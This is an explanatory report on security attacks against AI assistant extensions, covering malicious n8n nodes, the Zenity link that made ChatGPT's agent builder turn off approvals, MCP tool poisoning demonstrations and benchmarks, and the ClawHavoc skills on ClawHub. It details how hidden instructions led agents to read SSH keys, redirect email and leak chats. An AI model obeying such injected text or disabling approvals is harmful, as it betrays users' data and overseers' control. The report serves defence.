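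OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that a plugin can now contain apps, skills or both. Many apps work much like the 2023 plugins, with the model choosing what to send to a publisher's server. But some plugins include MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. These servers, and skills that run with the user's privileges, can reach far more than a 2023 plugin could.

Review has become more thorough. *How to publish your MCP app on ChatGPT*, a guide from Alpic, which hosts such apps, describes the process for a plugin with a remote server. The publisher verifies its identity and submits five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. OpenAI scans the skills and the server's tools. After publication, it scans the server daily and holds back new tools until it approves them. These checks cover some later changes that once escaped review, but a publisher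 can still change what its server does with the data a tool receives without changing the tool itself.

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Plugins* ban several practices that researchers found in the earlier products. Publishers may not collect passwords or API keys, ask for the full conversation history, show advertisements or tell the model to prefer their plugin over others. The last two rules would have excluded Healthy Chef's advertising Action and Expedia's 2023 description.

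ChatGPT now handles confirmation itself. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- "Always ask" requires approval before the assistant reads anything or makes a change.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve those actions automatically.
- "Allow all actions" removes the prompts for supported actions, and is available only for some individual apps or accounts.

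If a tool sends data elsewhere, for example by email, its publisher must label it as making a change so that ChatGPT can ask the user first. This addresses part of the problem Rehberger found with read operations. But even a search sends its search terms to the app's server. A malicious app could ask for private details as search terms, and a user who allows read actions might never see a confirmation request.

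Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review. If a user switches to a stricter permission level, an app keeps the access it was already granted until the user disconnects the account.

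## Shared workflows and the credentials they hold: the n8n case

Workflow platforms such as n8n, Zapier and IFTTT connect online services that were not built to work together. A workflow is a chain of steps that starts with a trigger, such as a new email, and may read from one account and write to another. The user connects each account once, and the platform stores the API key or OAuth token so that the workflow can run unattended. *n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026), an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, points out that a single n8n installation can hold the credentials for dozens of services, including a company's advertising, payment and customer accounts.

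AI agents can draw on the same store. According to n8n's *Release notes*, agents built in n8n can use nodes and whole workflows as tools. A malicious node can therefore run because an agent selected it, not only because a person placed it in a workflow.

### Templates and community nodes

People share both templates and community nodes, and the two carry different risks. A template is a ready-made workflow that specifies the steps, their order and their settings. It is mostly configuration and runs on nodes that are already installed. A community node is a program that adds a new kind of step.

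A workflow refers to each credential by an ID, so whoever imports a template connects their own accounts to it. The risk is that the template then misuses their data. For example, a step they overlooked could copy every incoming invoice to a stranger's spreadsheet.

Flaws in the platform can let configuration act as code. OSV's *CVE-2026-71539*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a logged-in n8n user could misuse the step that copies code repositories to plant files, which n8n loaded as a new node after a restart. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/N8n package* describes another flaw, which required no new code. A user who managed log settings could name a credential from someone else's project, and n8n would decrypt it and send it to an address the user chose. n8n was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it had the right to read the credential and the user did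 not. Both flaws required an account on the affected installation, and n8n has fixed them.

### The fake Google Ads node

In January 2026, Endor Labs reported a group of malicious community nodes on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The one that Raj and Plate took apart was called n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit and had no clear description. Inside n8n's editor, however, it appeared as "Google Ads", and users could not tell it from an official integration. The theft worked as follows:

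1. Someone installed the package as a community node.
2. A user added the Google Ads step to a workflow, and n8n showed a form for the account's credentials. The package had defined the form's fields. Most were the ones a real integration would need, but there was also a suspicious one for a "License Key".
3. n8n encrypted the entries and saved them in its database. Nothing left the machine at this point.
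4. When the workflow ran, the node requested its credential through n8n's standard function. n8n decrypted it and returned it as plain text. The node then sent it to the attacker's server, in a routine that posed as a licence check.

Encryption protects the stored credentials if someone copies the database, but not from a node that is supposed to use them. Even a genuine Google Ads node needs the readable token to log in, so n8n decrypts the token and passes it to the node. n8n does not isolate the node's code in a sandbox, so nothing limited where the node could send the token.

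The stolen data included a refresh token, which lets software keep obtaining access without another login. To shut the attacker out, the victim therefore had to revoke the token at Google as well as uninstall the node. Raj and Plate recommend connecting separate accounts with as few privileges as possible. This limits what a thief can do with a token, as do narrow OAuth scopes.

The code they published took only the credential entered for that node and details identifying the computer. They warn that one bad node exposes all of a victim's connected services. This package did not do that, but the warning is reasonable because community nodes run with the same access as n8n itself.

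### Downloads and removals

The Hacker News (2026) listed eight malicious packages with about 28,000 downloads in total. Two have the same download count, 4,241, so one of those counts may be a copying error. Endor Labs later confirmed a ninth package, with 2,863 downloads, and judged three others from the same publishers harmless.

These download counts are weak evidence of how many people lost credentials, because mirrors and security scanners download npm packages automatically, often once for each new version. The most downloaded package, with 8,385 downloads, had gone through 77 versions, and Raj and Plate recorded only 80 downloads a week for it.

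By 13 January, npm had replaced four of the nine packages with security placeholders and removed three. Another was marked deprecated. The ninth was still available, and its publisher had released new versions while the others were being taken down.

People who run their own n8n installation can switch community nodes off altogether. According to n8n's *GUI installation* guide, the company also keeps a blocklist of nodes that its software refuses to install. A blocklist works only after someone has identified the package, though, and new ones have kept appearing:

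- In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-6071* (2026) recorded a node named as a security test that looked for the host machine's cloud credentials when a workflow ran.
- In July, OSV's *MAL-2026-10774* (2026) recorded a supposed API finder that opened remote access to the host.
- Five days later, OSV's *MAL-2026-10999* (2026) recorded a package imitating part of n8n itself. Its node did nothing, while a separate file read stored cloud credentials.
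- In September, OffSeq's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-moonlet-helpers (npm)* (2026) listed another.

Both July packages ran their harmful code as soon as a program loaded the relevant file. Unlike the fake Google Ads node, they did not need a user to fill in a form or run a workflow.

### Who can install a node, and what n8n checks

Only an owner or administrator can install a community node, but every member of the installation can then use it, according to n8n's *Install verified community nodes* guide. A marketing employee who enters the company's Google Ads credentials may never have seen the npm page or the risk warning that the administrator accepted. Updates are manual, so administrators can inspect a new version before installing it.

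n8n's hosted service, n8n Cloud, does not offer unverified nodes. Verified nodes arrived in 2025, starting with about 25 that n8n had reviewed by hand, as AlternativeTo's *n8n Cloud now supports community-built nodes with in-editor installation* reported. Under n8n's *Verification guidelines*, a verified node may not read files or environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), and may not depend on outside packages. Each package should normally connect to just one service.

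These rules would exclude the later packages that searched the host for cloud credentials. They are less effective against the fake Google Ads node, which got its tokens through the same function that every legitimate node uses. To catch it, a reviewer would have to notice that the code also contacted a server that wasn't Google's, which the one-service rule makes easier to spot.

Since 1 May 2026, n8n has also required a provenance statement for nodes submitted for verification. n8n's *Building community nodes* describes this as a signed record of the repository, the exact source code version and the automated process that produced the package. It prevents a publisher from showing reviewers clean source code while uploading a package built from something else.

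Provenance does not prove that the source code is safe, or that the publisher still controls the repository. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a programming tool on npm, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that all ten had valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported a similar case the next month. Neither case involved an n8n node, but n8n relies on the same npm mechanism. n8n also vets each submission itself, which can take up to four weeks.

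Since 2026, n8n has also let administrators block whole types of node or credential, either across an installation or in one project. An administrator could, for example, block payment credentials in a project that does not need them.

### When every step has permission

A workflow can leak data even if its code has no access to files or the network. Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld (2018) demonstrated this in *If This Then What?*, using IFTTT ("If This Then That"). IFTTT's workflows, called applets, join a trigger to an action, and anyone with a free account can publish one. An applet may contain a short script, called filter code, that adjusts the action. IFTTT allowed these scripts only to read the trigger's data and fill in the action's settings.

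The researchers showed that this was enough to steal photos by building an applet that backed up new iPhone photos to Google Drive. IFTTT normally puts each photo at a public, randomly generated web address and tells Google Drive to fetch it from there. The researchers' filter code gave Google Drive an address on their own server instead. The server recorded the photo's original address, fetched the photo and passed it on to Google Drive, so the backup worked as the user expected. The applet only read photos and uploaded files to Google Drive, both of which the user had allowed.

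A second version hid private text in the address of an invisible image in an email, so the text leaked when the user opened the email. This also worked on Zapier and Microsoft Flow. The researchers attacked only their own test accounts.

IFTTT users could see which services an applet connected, but not its filter code or hidden settings. The applet's maker could change both at any time without telling users. Neither reading the description before installation nor checking the permissions would have revealed the leak.

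To estimate how many applets were exposed, the team labelled by hand the triggers and actions in a dataset of 279,828 applets. They marked 394 of the 1,426 triggers as private, such as those that read a user's location or voice commands, and 159 of the 891 actions as able to carry data to an outsider, for example by including a link or image. They then counted the applets that joined a private trigger to one of those actions.

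About 30 per cent of the IFTTT applets could have exposed private data, and these had roughly 8 million users. Makers other than IFTTT and the official service vendors had published 99 per cent of them. The researchers could not see the applets' filter code and did not find that any of them was stealing data. The 30 per cent figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as private. For instance, they labelled news articles public, although a person's choice of articles can be revealing.

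### Checking where the data goes

Bastys and colleagues proposed a quick fix and a more precise one. The quick fix sorts applets into private and public. A private applet could handle personal data but could not build web addresses out of text. This would block both attacks, but also harmless applets, such as one that emails a private note under a logo loaded from the web.

The more precise fix, information-flow control, tracks data through the program. A monitor labels everything from a private trigger as private, along with anything the filter code computes from it. The monitor stops the applet if private data influences an address that is not on an approved list. Researchers have since adapted the idea for language-model agents.

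The researchers define security by comparing runs. Let *B* be the set of unapproved addresses, and let *s*|*B* be the list of those addresses that appear in an output *s*. Take any two completed runs that start with the same public data but may have different private data, and call their outputs *s*₁ and *s*₂. The filter code is secure if

*s*₁|*B* = *s*₂|*B*.

Under this condition, changing the private data never changes which unapproved addresses the output contains, so an attacker who watches requests to those addresses learns nothing about the data. The condition also covers indirect leaks, such as code that loads one image if a payment is large and another if it is small, which reveals the payment's rough size without copying the amount into an address. The team proved that any filter code their monitor allows to finish meets the condition.

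The fact that an applet ran can be sensitive. If an applet notifies parents that their children have come home, even a fixed logo loaded from the maker's server reveals when they arrived. For these applets, the monitor allows only approved addresses.

The team tested the monitor on secure and insecure versions of 30 applet scenarios. It stopped all 30 insecure versions and wrongly blocked one secure version. The test was small. IFTTT keeps applet code closed, so the researchers took code from forums or recreated it themselves.

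IFTTT acknowledged the design flaw and rated it high severity. Zapier, which reviewed code by hand before publication, agreed to let the researchers try to get disguised code past its reviewers. Microsoft said it was looking into ways to reduce the problem.

### A link that built a malicious agent

In July 2026, researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used a victim's connected accounts without stealing a credential or getting anyone to install a component. It targeted the builder for Workspace Agents, agents that can run on a schedule and work across services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. In the builder, a user describes the agent in conversation, connects accounts, decides which actions need approval, and publishes the agent.

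Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, found that a web link could contain instructions for the builder. The builder followed them as soon as someone opened the link, without asking for confirmation. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one account already connected. Because the account was already connected, ChatGPT showed no new consent screen.

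In the researchers' test, one click led the builder to create an agent, attach the victim's accounts and turn off the approval normally required before sending email. The builder then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for new instructions from the attacker and emailed back the results. The victim did not need to click again or keep ChatGPT open.

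Zenity Labs traced the attack to two weaknesses. First, an outsider's link could make changes in a logged-in user's account, similar to the older web attack behind Rehberger's cross-plugin request forgery. Second, the builder could change approval settings in response to a written instruction, so the text that contained the agent's instructions could also turn off the safeguard against them.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 4 June 2026, OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, and Zenity made it public on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and there was no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. The fix closes the route through a link, but it would not by itself stop the builder from turning off approvals if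 a harmful instruction reached it another way. Approval settings are therefore safer outside the conversation, where only the user can change them.

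## Hidden instructions in MCP tool descriptions

An MCP server can obtain a user's data through the text that describes its tools, without the kind of code the fake Google Ads node needed to steal tokens. The publisher hides instructions in a tool description, which the model reads in full but the user usually sees only in shortened form, if at all. This attack is usually called tool poisoning, a name that comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

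### From connection to tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the messages that pass between a host assistant and a server. With a weather tool, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The host assistant connects to the server and requests its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. The weather tool has one input, a location, with a short description of its own.
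3. The host assistant puts all this into the model's context, next to the tools of every other connected server.
4. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model picks the tool and writes the argument, "New York".
5. The host assistant sends the call to the server, perhaps after asking the user to approve it.
6. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which also goes into the context.

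The publisher's text reaches the model through the tool description, the descriptions of the inputs and the results. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol sets no limit on the length or content of a tool description.

The model receives the tool description at step 3, before the user gives approval at step 5. The security company Trail of Bits calls attacks that exploit this gap "line jumping". Its paper *Jumping the line* describes a test in which a tool description falsely stated that the user's operating system needed an extra prefix on every command. The prefix opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications in the test added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

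Line jumping bypasses two of the protocol's protections. The user is supposed to consent before a tool acts, but the harmful tool never has to run. Servers are also supposed to be isolated from one another, and although they have no direct connection, text the model reads from one server can influence the calls it writes to another. ChatGPT plugins had the same weakness in 2023, when the AMZPRO plugin's description changed the language of unrelated replies.

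### An addition tool that collected private files

Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025 on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The demonstration used a malicious MCP server with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a piece of text called a "sidenote". The tool's description began with a plain account of addition, followed by instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and copy their contents into the sidenote. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other was an SSH key, which can let whoever holds it log in to the user's other machines. The description also included instructions to discuss the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

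When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server in the sidenote of its call to the addition tool.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its confirmation window showed the tool's name and a simplified view of the arguments. The SSH key did not appear even in the expanded view. The user saw a request to add two numbers and had no reason to refuse it.

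Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* acknowledges that a malicious server on the user's own computer could have read those files without the model's help. Tool poisoning is more useful to a publisher whose server runs elsewhere or in a sandbox, because the model can fetch files that the server cannot open. It also gives the publisher access to accounts that the user has connected through other servers.

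### How one server can misuse another

Invariant Labs' second test connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one with an addition tool. This time, the addition tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to one particular address. Cursor's agent sent the user's emails there even when the user had named a different recipient, and the attack did not require anyone to ask for an addition.

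Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied the same method to private messages. The user had connected a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and a malicious server whose only tool returned a fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained instructions for using the trusted server's sending tool, telling the agent to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's and add any chats it had already retrieved. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent the chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp, without ever calling the fact tool. To get past the user's first approval, the malicious server had shown a harmless description and replaced it later.

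Cursor again displayed a confirmation window. It showed a phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list might not check, and a message that seemed to be just a short greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, so the user had to scroll sideways to see them, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

Sandboxing the malicious server would not have prevented this, because the server ran no harmful code and sent nothing itself. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, since the assistant read and sent messages from the user's own account.

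Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. The text that had worked in a tool description failed as a message until the researchers adapted it. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a malicious publisher has an advantage over an outsider who can only send messages.

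### Taking the conversation

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* describes an attack that needs neither private files nor a second server. The malicious tool was disguised as a spellchecker that also checked for compliance with company rules. Its description instructed the model to send the tool the entire conversation, including results from other tools, once the words "thank you" appeared. The server then received the conversation up to that point as an ordinary tool argument.

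People paste passwords and API keys into chats when troubleshooting, and they also discuss unreleased products and medical records. An attacker could replace the trigger phrase "thank you" with a pattern, such as a number in the format of a bank account, so that the tool stays inactive until something valuable appears. Trail of Bits argues that a careful attacker would prefer stealing conversations to running commands on the user's machine, which is easier to detect and may yield nothing worth selling. A window that showed the tool's arguments in full would reveal the theft, although a large amount of text would look less suspicious in a spellchecker's arguments than in an addition tool's.

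### MCPTox

These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work, but not how often. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning using the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which contained 353 tools in total.

In each test, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it wrote. The attack succeeded only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action. Language models helped to write the 1,348 test cases, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand. The attacks were of three types:

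| What the poisoned description did | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Added a harmful step to the tool the user needed | A clock tool that required the model to read a private key first | 36.7% |
| Set a rule for other tools | A "security check" that required reading the key before any file operation | 26.7% |
| Changed a detail of a genuine call | A rule that replaced the recipient of an email | 46.7% |

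Changing a detail probably worked best because the model was still making the kind of call the user had asked for.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini, 70.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 61.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 34.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest was 5.1 per cent, for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off.

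Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9 per cent of the failures, the description misled the model into calling the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers did not count as a success.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Their evidence is strong for reasoning. Turning it on raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 27.1 per cent against the 14-billion one and 58.5 per cent against the 32-billion one.

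MCPTox recorded the actions models attempted, but not whether any data left a machine, and its tests included no user who could reject a suspicious call. Later researchers found stronger attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, a program that automatically generates poisoned descriptions and reached a success rate of 84.2 per cent.

### Tests on models from 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, recorded the tool calls and also ran the tools. In July 2026 they tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models across 12 setups: OpenAI's plain programming interface and 11 frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. They planted a secret in a folder on the test machine and used a server to log any attempt to send it out.

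The attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9 per cent of those that gave a result. Most of these successes were harmful tool calls, and in 255 the secret verifiably reached the logging server. That number understates the danger, because many of the calls went to dummy tools that the researchers had built not to forward anything.

The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
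|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An assistant's exposure to known attacks of this kind therefore depends heavily on its model. Refusals are no longer rare in the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times in 530 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

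More capable models are no longer consistently more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models resisted hidden instructions far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model.

The low rates at the top of the table call for some caution. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9 per cent in MCPTox but 3.6 per cent here, which suggests that much of the difference between the two studies comes from the choice of attacks and the counting method. Every model also faced the same scenarios, which came from published techniques that may have been in newer models' training data. An attacker who writes new text for a particular model could do better.

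### What the surrounding software contributes

Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that checked the content of tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the 12 setups had overall attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The rate for Pydantic AI was 16.6 per cent because it rejects a server whose tool has the same name as an existing one. The rate for AG2 was 4.6 per cent because its software rarely completed the outgoing call. Neither behaviour was meant as a defence against tool poisoning.

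*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven finished applications, most of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline showed every argument before a tool call, but almost a year after the WhatsApp demonstration, users still had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

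The same model behaved more safely in some applications than in others, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't support that conclusion because they hardly varied the model. Shaikh and Montaruli varied it widely and found the opposite, but they tested frameworks in which nobody could approve or refuse tool calls. These results give good reason to choose both the application and the model carefully.

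### Defences

Invariant Labs recommends that host assistants display tool descriptions in full and mark which parts only the model would normally see. This would have exposed the addition tool's hidden instructions to anyone who read its description. But a user may connect several servers with dozens of tools, and few people will read all that text.

Showing the full arguments of each call is less demanding for the user, because they appear just before the call runs. A private key in a request to add two numbers is easy to spot, but an unfamiliar phone number is harder to notice, and someone who approves dozens of calls a day soon stops reading them. Trail of Bits adds that people often consult an assistant about things they do not know well, so they may not recognise a harmful command when they see it.

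Keeping servers apart protects data without relying on the user's attention. If the fact-of-the-day tool and the WhatsApp server had never shared a context, the tool's description could not have affected the messages. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency advises organisations to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a public weather tool is kept apart from health records. This is less convenient, since many people use MCP to combine services. The agency also recommends a filter that lets outgoing traffic reach only approved addresses. Such a filter could block a malicious remote server, but not the WhatsApp attack, in which the data travelled through a service the user had approved.

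Separate contexts do not protect data that the user shares in a session with the malicious server. Trail of Bits' fake spellchecker, for example, needed only the data in its own conversation.

Automatic scanning can stop the more obvious attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checked tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2 per cent. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that referred the model to another tool on the same server, which is often useful advice. Some of the attacks it missed were in tool results rather than descriptions.

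False alarms also make it hard to tell how common tool poisoning is. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of it in 5.5 per cent. Some of those servers may be harmless, because an honest description can contain wording that looks like an attack.

Another option, proposed by Wang and colleagues, is to compare each call with the user's request before it runs and block those that do not fit. This could catch an email to someone the user never named, wherever the instruction to send it came from. The check is harder when the request is vague, such as "sort out my inbox", because many calls would fit.

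### What the maintainers expect of host assistants

The Model Context Protocol's general rules treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rules also require host assistants to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. The maintainers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce these rules.

"Untrusted" is hard to define for text that the model has to read. When the maintainers were designing the "read-only" flag and similar hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a flag could be if nobody could trust it. A host assistant can ignore a flag, but it cannot hide a tool's description from the model and still expect the model to use the tool properly. In practice, it has to let the model read the description and restrict what the model can do afterwards. The maintainers noted in March 2026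 that most host assistants still treat installation as a sign of trust, so they trust a malicious server as soon as someone adds it.

The specification's page on tools is less strict about consent than the general rules. It states that a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, and that host assistants "should" show the inputs before sending them, to prevent data theft. In technical standards, "should" leaves developers free to do otherwise if they have a reason. In 2025, Willison urged developers to read "should" as "must".

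Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit replied to a report about changed descriptions that the protection was "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain, which makes a popular framework, said its library was meant to pass information on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the maker of the Haystack framework, said they treat MCP servers as trusted.

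The maintainers have a good argument for leaving the review of tool calls to the host assistant, which is the only part of the system that has the user's request, the tools of every connected server and the proposed call. A server's own checks cannot be relied on, and a library that only carries messages has no information about what the user wanted. But someone who builds an agent directly on one of these frameworks is making the host assistant, and has to add the review that the framework leaves out.

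## ClawHub: malicious skills in an open marketplace

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Deng and colleagues studied, runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands, handle files and send network requests. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first released it as Clawdbot and briefly renamed it Moltbot. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, the project passed 100,000 stars on GitHub in January 2026 and 250,000 by March. Most users find and install skills through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

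### What an installed skill could reach

In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub by uploading a SKILL.md file. Nobody reviewed the skill first, and OpenClaw did not run it in a sandbox unless the user set one up. Snyk (2026), a security company, listed what a skill gained on installation:

- commands on the user's machine;
- reading and changing files;
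- credentials stored in settings files and environment variables;
- messages through email, Slack, WhatsApp and other channels;
- the agent's memory.

ClawHub received fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January and more than 500 a day by early February, far too many for a small project to check by hand.

### A warning from October 2025

Researchers had described the danger in the same month that Anthropic introduced skills. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) tested a version of the PowerPoint attack that Zhao and colleagues later described. They added the backup step, with its hidden upload, to one of Anthropic's own skills.

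When Claude Code asked permission to run the Python commands it needed for editing, the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. That approval usually also covered the backup script, so the upload ran without another prompt. Claude Code then told the user that it had made a backup.

The upload failed in Claude's web version, which allowed outgoing traffic only to services that supply software packages. The researchers changed the skill so that Claude ended its reply with a link containing a password from the last slide. The password would leak if the user opened the link.

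An attacker who hides instructions in an email may need many attempts to find wording that the model follows. Schmotz and colleagues argue that a skill is easier to exploit because the model already treats every line of it as an instruction. They expected that scanning skills with a language model would help, but thought the scanner would struggle to tell a legitimate step, such as sharing a file with the user's team, from an almost identical one that shares it with an outsider.

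Their tests showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it works. They also assumed that the user grants lasting approval without reading every file, as many people do.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skills appeared on ClawHub about three months later. OpenSourceMalware, the first group to document them, found 28 that attackers had published between 27 and 29 January 2026. It eventually counted 386. On 1 and 2 February, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. Koi (2026) identified 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot did much of the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked each finding.

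More than 100 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 57 as utilities for YouTube. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. A smaller group offered to connect the agent to Gmail, Calendar and Google Drive.

Nearly all of them worked in the same way:

1. The user installed a skill with a useful-sounding purpose and professional documentation.
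2. A "Prerequisites" section stated that the skill needed a helper program before it would work.
3. On Windows, the instructions were to download the helper and run it. On a Mac, they were to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into Terminal, the program for typing commands.
4. The helper was malware, or the command downloaded malware from the attacker's server and started it.

VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus engines, examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code of its own. No engine flagged the skill, but 16 flagged the Mac program it eventually led to. The same account had published at least 314 other skills or variants on ClawHub, all of them malicious, so a large part of the campaign may have come from one publisher.

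Either the user or the agent could carry out the false prerequisite. A sandbox around OpenClaw can contain the command if the agent runs it, but doesn't protect a user who pastes it into Terminal, outside the sandbox.

On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it takes:

- passwords from Keychain, Apple's password store;
- data saved in browsers, including Chrome, Safari and Firefox;
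- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet;
- Telegram sessions and chat logs;
- files from the desktop and documents folders;
- SSH keys and the history of typed commands.

The Windows program could record keystrokes and capture API keys and other credentials, including those OpenClaw used. These programs searched the whole machine, whereas a fake n8n node got only the credential that a user typed into its form.

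Deleting a malicious skill did not necessarily end the attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some of the early skills posed as automatic updaters and added a scheduled task to the computer, which kept the attacker's connection open after the skill was deleted.

The six malicious skills outside the main campaign were more varied. Two searched the betting site Polymarket as promised, but also gave the attacker remote control of the machine when the user ran a search. Three relied on a fake login tool. The last posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address, without separate malware.

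By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the marketplace had fallen from about 12 to under 8 per cent. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners. These figures don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost data.

### What Snyk's audit counted

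Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, another catalogue, in early February. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues describe the method in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Detectors that combine fixed rules with language models flagged suspicious skills, and human reviewers confirmed 76 of these as malicious. The detectors flagged 534 skills, or 13.4 per cent, for at least one critical issue, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download.

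| Detector | 100 most-used skills on skills.sh | All of ClawHub | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious download | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Insecure handling of credentials | 5% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Reading outside content | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |

Snyk flagged security issues in 1,467 skills, about 37 per cent of the total, according to the technical report and the table in its blog post. The post's headline wrongly described these as "1467 malicious payloads". It also put prompt injection at 36 per cent, although the detector for it flagged only 2.6 per cent of ClawHub's skills.

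Many of the flagged skills were just carelessly designed. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) describes 283 that exposed API keys or personal data this way. Others were flagged for reading web pages, which may be all the user wants them to do. Reading web pages leaves these skills open to prompt injection by outsiders, but their publishers have done nothing malicious.

The 91 per cent figure shows how often malicious skills contained deceptive text, but the audit did not test how often agents obeyed it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define prompt injection as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. A sample scan in the blog post applied the label to a false prerequisite of the ClawHavoc kind, which could deceive the user as easily as the model. The researchers argue that the text and the code reinforce each other, because an instruction to ignore security warnings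 can prepare the agent to run a script it would otherwise reject.

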